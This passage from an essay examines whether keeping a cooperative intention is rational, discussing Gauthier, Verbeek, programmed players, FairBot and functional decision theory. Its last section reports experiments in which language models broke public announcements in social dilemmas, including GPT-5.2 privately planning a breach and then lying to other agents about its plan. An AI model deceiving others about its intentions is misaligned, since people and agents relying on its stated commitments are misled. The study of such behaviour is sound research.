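| **Toxin drinker** | A million dollars and a day's illness | A million dollars | Nothing |
| **Buyer of the painting** | 2 | 3 | 1 |

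Bratman's test compares keeping the commitment with abandoning it. Ulysses passes, but the toxin drinker will look back on a day of illness that gained him nothing, and the buyer on a payment he didn't need to make. A player who has just cooperated with a cooperator is in the buyer's position, since she got 2 and could have had 3 by defecting. If she knows in advance that she would fail the test, she faces Kavka's puzzle again and may be unable to form the intention to cooperate.

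Gauthier compares keeping the commitment with never having made it. In a passage from 1994 that Mintoff quotes, he allows a person to act on a commitment as long as her life goes better than it would have gone without one. By this test the buyer ought to pay, because paying yields 2 and never committing yields 1, and the toxin drinker ought to drink. The dispute is over whether someone who can still keep or abandon the commitment should be guided by this comparison or by a comparison of those two options. If separability holds, the payoff from never having committed is irrelevant by then. Gauthier needs a reason for rejecting separability that doesn't presuppose his comparison.

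Gauthier also became more cautious about when to make such commitments. According to Verbeek, *Morals by Agreement* recommended a commitment if its expected payoff was higher than that of the alternatives, but by 1994 Gauthier had ruled out cooperative commitments that had any chance of not being beneficial. Suppose a player thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to cooperate. Cooperating brings her 1.8 points on average, more than the 1 point from mutual defection, so the commitment passes the earlier test. But it fails the later one, because she has a one in ten chance of getting nothing.

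Claire Finkelstein tries to justify the act by treating the intention and carrying it out as a single package. On this view, a rational person chooses the package for its overall value, and that value makes each part rational. For the buyer, the package of intending to pay and paying is worth 2, and the only other package he can honestly choose beforehand is worth 1. Yet once he has the painting, he can still refuse to pay. Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, finds this tension in resolute choice generally, which looks compelling from one perspective, but not the perspective from which it could guide what the agent does.

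### "I will if you will"

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the sale of the painting, neither player moves first, and each might intend to cooperate if the other will. According to Verbeek, Smith objects in *Deriving Morality from Rationality* (1991) that two such intentions will not commit anyone to cooperating. If both players cooperate, they do what they intended, but if both defect, neither has broken her intention, because the condition for cooperating was never met. The two intentions exclude only the outcomes in which one player exploits the other, so the players could still get either 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting.

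Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximizer, which Mintoff quotes, refers to the likelihood that others will cooperate, so each player can calculate what to do without first knowing what the other has resolved. But if both players start by estimating this likelihood at 30 per cent, both defect, and if both start at 70 per cent, both cooperate. The result bears out their expectations in each case, so they cannot use the definition to decide which estimate to start with.

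David Velleman suggests a way for two people to share an intention, much as one person can finish a story that another has begun. Robins (2002) describes the exchange in his review of Velleman's essay collection, *The Possibility of Practical Reason*. One person says "I will if you will", and the other answers "Then I will" instead of repeating the condition. Raimo Tuomela objects that the answer is short for "Then I will, given that you will, given that I will", and so on without end. Robins thinks Velleman is on the right track but needs to do more to meet this objection.

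If the answer is unconditional, it satisfies the first player's condition, and the regress stops. The second player then needs a reason to believe that the first meant what he said, since she will get 0 if he didn't. Even if he did mean it, he can still gain a point by defecting, and so can she. So Velleman's exchange could answer Smith's objection, but not the earlier ones.

### Whether success can justify a way of reasoning

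All the arguments for cooperation so far have appealed to the fact that two cooperators do better than two defectors. Verbeek uses McClennen's term "pragmatic foundationalism" for the doctrine that success is both necessary and sufficient for a way of choosing to be rational. Gauthier and McClennen rely on the necessity of success to reject the orthodox theory, whose followers do worse, and on its sufficiency to recommend their own theories, whose followers do better.

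Velleman objects that this kind of argument is circular. Anyone who chooses a standard of rational choice because it is advantageous is already applying such a standard, and the question was which standards are correct. He thinks we must find the right standard by theoretical reasoning, as we do when we ask what counts as good evidence. Robins agrees that the question is theoretical but denies that the argument is circular, because we can also investigate theoretically whether a principle would defeat its own purpose if people adopted it.

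Verbeek hesitates over the charge too, because it holds only if accepting a way of choosing means believing it is correct, and a committed pragmatist will deny this. His own argument relies on an analogy between action and belief. An investigator can be careful and still reach a false belief, or be careless and guess the truth. Likewise, someone who cares only about money and is neutral about risk should prefer a 10 per cent chance of $100 to a certain $1, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. Getting nothing, as she will nine times out of ten, doesn't make her choice irrational, just as winning wouldn't make a foolish choice rational.

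This analogy alone does not refute Gauthier, who could reply that he was always talking about expected success. Verbeek also argues from choices whose outcomes are certain. McClennen's decision tree seems to show that resolute choice gets the agent her best outcome, A. But she prefers A only when B is also in the comparison, and she prefers C when comparing just A and C. Calling A the best outcome therefore requires a further argument.

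His example is again the agent who chooses among three lotteries so as to minimise her greatest possible regret. If she compares only A and B, choosing A could cost her $5 in the first event, while choosing B could cost her $9 in the third. The comparisons in pairs are:

| Options compared | Greatest regret | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 5, B 9 | A |
| B and C | B 5, C 10 | B |
| A and C | A 8, C 6 | C |

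Verbeek remarks that B wins every pairwise comparison, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The prizes listed in his text differ from those in his table, but both sets produce this cycle. Correcting his remark helps his argument, because if no lottery wins all its pairwise comparisons, the agent's preferences over pairs cannot identify a best one. Only her concern with regret, which keeps B in the comparison, makes it rational for her to be resolute about A.

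Other agents with similar preference patterns should plan differently. A potential addict might most like to try a drug once and stop, but he should refuse the first dose if he will lack the willpower to refuse the next. The eleven-year-old Mark should let his preferences change. Verbeek concludes that no single way of planning is right for everyone. Success is one consideration among several, and we can require at most that agents have a justified belief that their way of choosing will not fail in the circumstances.

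This weakens the argument that cooperation is rational because of its benefits. It also weakens a familiar complaint against defectors. If success is not necessary for rationality, the poor result of two players who defect and get 1 each does not show that they reasoned badly. Gauthier and McClennen then lose their main reason for abandoning forward-looking deliberation.

Part of Verbeek's own argument about the painting still holds. Although he rejects success as the test of a way of reasoning, he can still count the buyer's extra point as a reason for forming a particular intention. But he cannot defend the primacy of intention by pointing out that buyers who accept it get their paintings, so he needs some other ground for thinking that a reason to intend to pay is also a reason to pay. Ulysses could distrust his later judgment, the mother could appeal to fairness, and the regretful agent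 could keep B in mind, but a player who judges the payoffs correctly and simply prefers 3 to 2 has none of these reasons.

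## Cooperation between programs and in decision theories built on commitment

In his 2007 and 2008 papers, Verbeek argues from cases about people and does not discuss machines, so the comparison with machines rests on other authors' work. In the painting case, the seller cannot see how the buyer will decide tomorrow, and the buyer can change his mind. A computer program might avoid both difficulties. If other players can read the program's decision rule, and the program has to follow it, cooperation may not need a reason that comes from an earlier intention.

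### Danielson's programmed players

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson tested Gauthier's theory by writing its players as computer programs. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps 1994) describes the contest with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Two programs meet once, and each can work out the other's strategy before it moves. Danielson insisted on single meetings because he thought cooperating for the sake of later rounds was just a form of selfishness.

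Gauthier's constrained maximizer becomes a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with any player that will cooperate with it. Danielson saw no reason to cooperate with players that would cooperate anyway. His reciprocal cooperator exploits them, and cooperates only with players whose own cooperation is conditional. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
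|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against every opponent, the reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as any other player, and it gets one point more than the conditional cooperator against an unconditional cooperator.

Whether cooperators are conditional or reciprocal also affects which other players survive. Suppose half of a population are conditional cooperators, a quarter cooperate unconditionally and a quarter always defect. The conditional cooperators average 1.75 points and the other two groups 1.5 each. The conditional cooperators help the unconditional ones survive, and the defectors exploit the unconditional ones. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they average 2 points and the defectors still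 average 1.5, but the unconditional cooperators drop to 0.5. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out, defectors get only 1 point per meeting and die out as well.

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Philipps compares it to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve, and he concludes that this attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. Verbeek's fair person would not exploit an unconditional cooperator, so the reciprocal cooperator, the most successful program in this contest, lacks one of the virtues that Verbeek set out to justify.

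### Programs that read each other's text

Two conditional cooperators face the circle that Mintoff described, since each must know what the other will do before it can decide. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided the circle in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his game, players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program receives the other's text before it moves. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues call one of his programs CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so it doesn't have to predict what the other program will do.

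Suppose the other player has submitted CliqueBot. A player's options are then:

| She submits | CliqueBot's move | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | 2 |
| Another program, which defects | Defects | 1 |
| Another program, which cooperates | Defects | 0 |

She cannot get 3, because any change to her program also changes the other program's move. Neither player gains by submitting something else, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also safe to submit. It cooperates only with a copy of itself, so it never gets less than 1.

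Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 against a program that always defects. *Program Equilibrium* led to a more general result, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes as a folk theorem. Programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure alone. For example, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates three times in four, which gives their owners 1.5 and 2.25 points on average. This unfair arrangement can be as stable as a fair one if both programs defect against any unexpected text, because neither owner then gains by changing her program.

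CliqueBot also defects against a program that differs from it by a single space. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), solved this problem with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. If there is a proof that both copies cooperate, both will find it and cooperate, so the statement that they both cooperate will be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove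 that both copies cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues report that the result also holds for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is large enough.

At least for programs, this answers Smith's objection that two conditional intentions need not lead to cooperation. Two copies of FairBot can't both defect, because the logic of their proof search guarantees that they cooperate. FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as Gauthier's player does. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which exploits unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. It can do so because it cooperates only if it also finds a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

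Being able to read another program's source code does not help much if that program was written without cooperation with yours in mind. *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* describes a contest between 21 programs that could read each other's code. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and moved at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

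### Why a submitted program is not a rational commitment

A player can submit CliqueBot without giving up orthodox decision theory. Her choice of program affects the other program's move, so if she expects the other player to submit CliqueBot, she should submit it too, even if she is a straightforward maximizer. She makes no further decisions once the programs are running.

This is a causal commitment in Verbeek's sense, because CliqueBot's text leaves it no alternative. Shapiro claimed that a genuine decision removes the other options. Verbeek thought this was wrong about people, but it is true of a player who has submitted a program.

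The buyer of the painting could do something similar by giving the seller a payment order that he can't cancel. She could then safely hand over the painting, and he would not need Verbeek's argument. But if he can cancel the order once he has the painting, cancelling brings him 3 and leaving it in place brings him 2, so he again needs a reason not to reconsider. Readable decision rules make Verbeek's argument unnecessary only if the agent can't replace the rule after others have relied on it.

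Logicians have also modelled agents who form intentions and then deliberate further. In *Thinking before Acting*, Roy (2008) treats intentions as inputs to deliberation, alongside preferences and information. He models how intentions rule out options and how they help players coordinate in Hi-Lo games, where both players do best by choosing "high" together, less well by choosing "low" together, and worst if their choices differ. A player who expects the other to choose "high" gains nothing by abandoning her own intention to choose it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the other to cooperate gains a point by abandoning her intention to cooperate, so a model that lets an intention rule out defection assumes what Verbeek has to justify.

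### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a different way for an agent to evaluate her choice. Causal decision theory, the orthodox view in this debate, compares actions by their effects and holds fixed everything an action does not cause. In the prisoner's dilemma, that includes the other player's move, so defecting is always one point better. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure. The agent asks which output would have the best results, given that the same output may also determine what a copy of her does or what someone predicts about her.

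Suppose two players in separate rooms know that they follow exactly the same decision procedure. If it leads them to cooperate, each gets 2, and if it leads them to defect, each gets 1. According to the theory, they should therefore cooperate. Neither needs to have formed an intention beforehand or communicated with the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a case of Parfit's that closely resembles the sale of the painting. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Under functional decision theory, he should pay, even though he is already safe by then. Under the same theory, the buyer should pay if the seller can predict him well enough. Let p be the probability that the seller predicts correctly. A buyer who follows a procedure of paying has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, and one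 who follows a procedure of keeping the money has an expected payoff of p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Paying is better when p is above two thirds.

Verbeek reaches the same verdict about the buyer, but the part of the orthodox theory he gives up is purely forward-looking deliberation. He keeps its causal explanation of why the intention is beneficial. Yudkowsky and Soares give no weight to the fact that an agent has already decided. They reject the rule that an agent should hold fixed whatever her action does not cause. They then have to explain what would follow if a procedure that in fact outputs "defect" had output "cooperate", which is a hard question about a mathematical impossibility. Their buyer also violates separability, because he takes account of a prediction that the seller made the day before.

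Functional decision theory and Verbeek's account also differ on when to cooperate with someone who reasons differently. Suppose there is a probability m that the other player uses the same procedure as the agent, and that otherwise his choice is independent of hers. Cooperating gains her a point if he uses the same procedure and loses her a point if he doesn't, so functional decision theory recommends cooperating only if m is above one half. If she knows that he reasons differently and cannot predict her, it recommends defecting. For Verbeek, the other player need not resemble her, but he must recognise her intention and respond to it. Suppose a seller can tell today that a buyer sincerely intends to pay tomorrow, but the seller's response does not depend on whether the buyer will actually pay. The primacy of intention implies that the buyer should pay, while functional decision theory implies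 that he should keep the money.

Causal decision theorists can reply that the cooperative agents do better only because they get better options. Schwarz makes this point about Newcomb's problem in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. In that problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000, and a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if she foresees that the agent will take only that one. People who take one box choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while people who take both choose between nothing and $1,000. In the same way, an agent whose twin cooperates chooses between 2 and 3, and an agent whose twin defects chooses between 0 and 1, so defecting adds a point in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory largely by its better results, so Verbeek's objection to inferring rationality from success applies to them as well as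 to Gauthier.

Schwarz also describes a case in which being able to commit harms the agent. The second box is now empty, and the closed box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the closed box. The agent may also decide by tossing a coin, and the predictor cannot foresee the result. The agent then bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

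An agent who makes these choices one at a time can take one box, bet that the prediction was right and end up with $125. If she has to make both choices at once, she can't rationally choose that plan, because with $100 already in the box she would get $175 by taking both boxes and betting against the predictor. On the version of causal decision theory that Schwarz considers, her only rational plan is then to toss the coin and bet against the predictor. That plan earns her $75 on average, so she is better off if she cannot bind her later choice.

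### Language models that announce their plans

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the language model Kimi K2 write programs that received each other's source code. Each match was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and the model wrote new programs for each of ten matches. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and later relied mainly on the history of play, as tit-for-tat does. Because the dilemma was repeated, there was a reason to cooperate that did not depend on keeping an intention.

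Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in one-shot games. One was the Diner's Dilemma, a prisoner's dilemma in which several players split a restaurant bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one, but each player does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. The researchers told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its order. Across all six games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases.

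In the Diner's Dilemma, the published rates imply that GPT-5 ordered the expensive dish in all 24 situations, although it had promised to order the cheap one in 12 of them and the expensive one in the other 12. Llama 3.3 ordered the cheap dish in 9 of the 12 situations where it had promised to, and in all 12 where it had promised to order the expensive one. The promises seem to have made little difference to either model. However, the researchers had assigned the promises and told the models to maximize their payoffs, so the models had not formed intentions of their own that they could keep or abandon.

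*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which the models made their own plans. Groups of five played ten rounds, and in each round every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its announcements. In over nine tenths of these cases its private plan already described the breach, so it had usually lied to the others about its plan and then carried the plan out.

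GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless at least one player makes a sacrifice. In 27.9 per cent of cases it announced what it had privately planned and then did something else. That looks more like abandoning an intention, though the model had seen the other players' announcements before it acted. If it learned that someone else had promised to volunteer, that can be a good reason to reconsider a plan on Bratman's theory.
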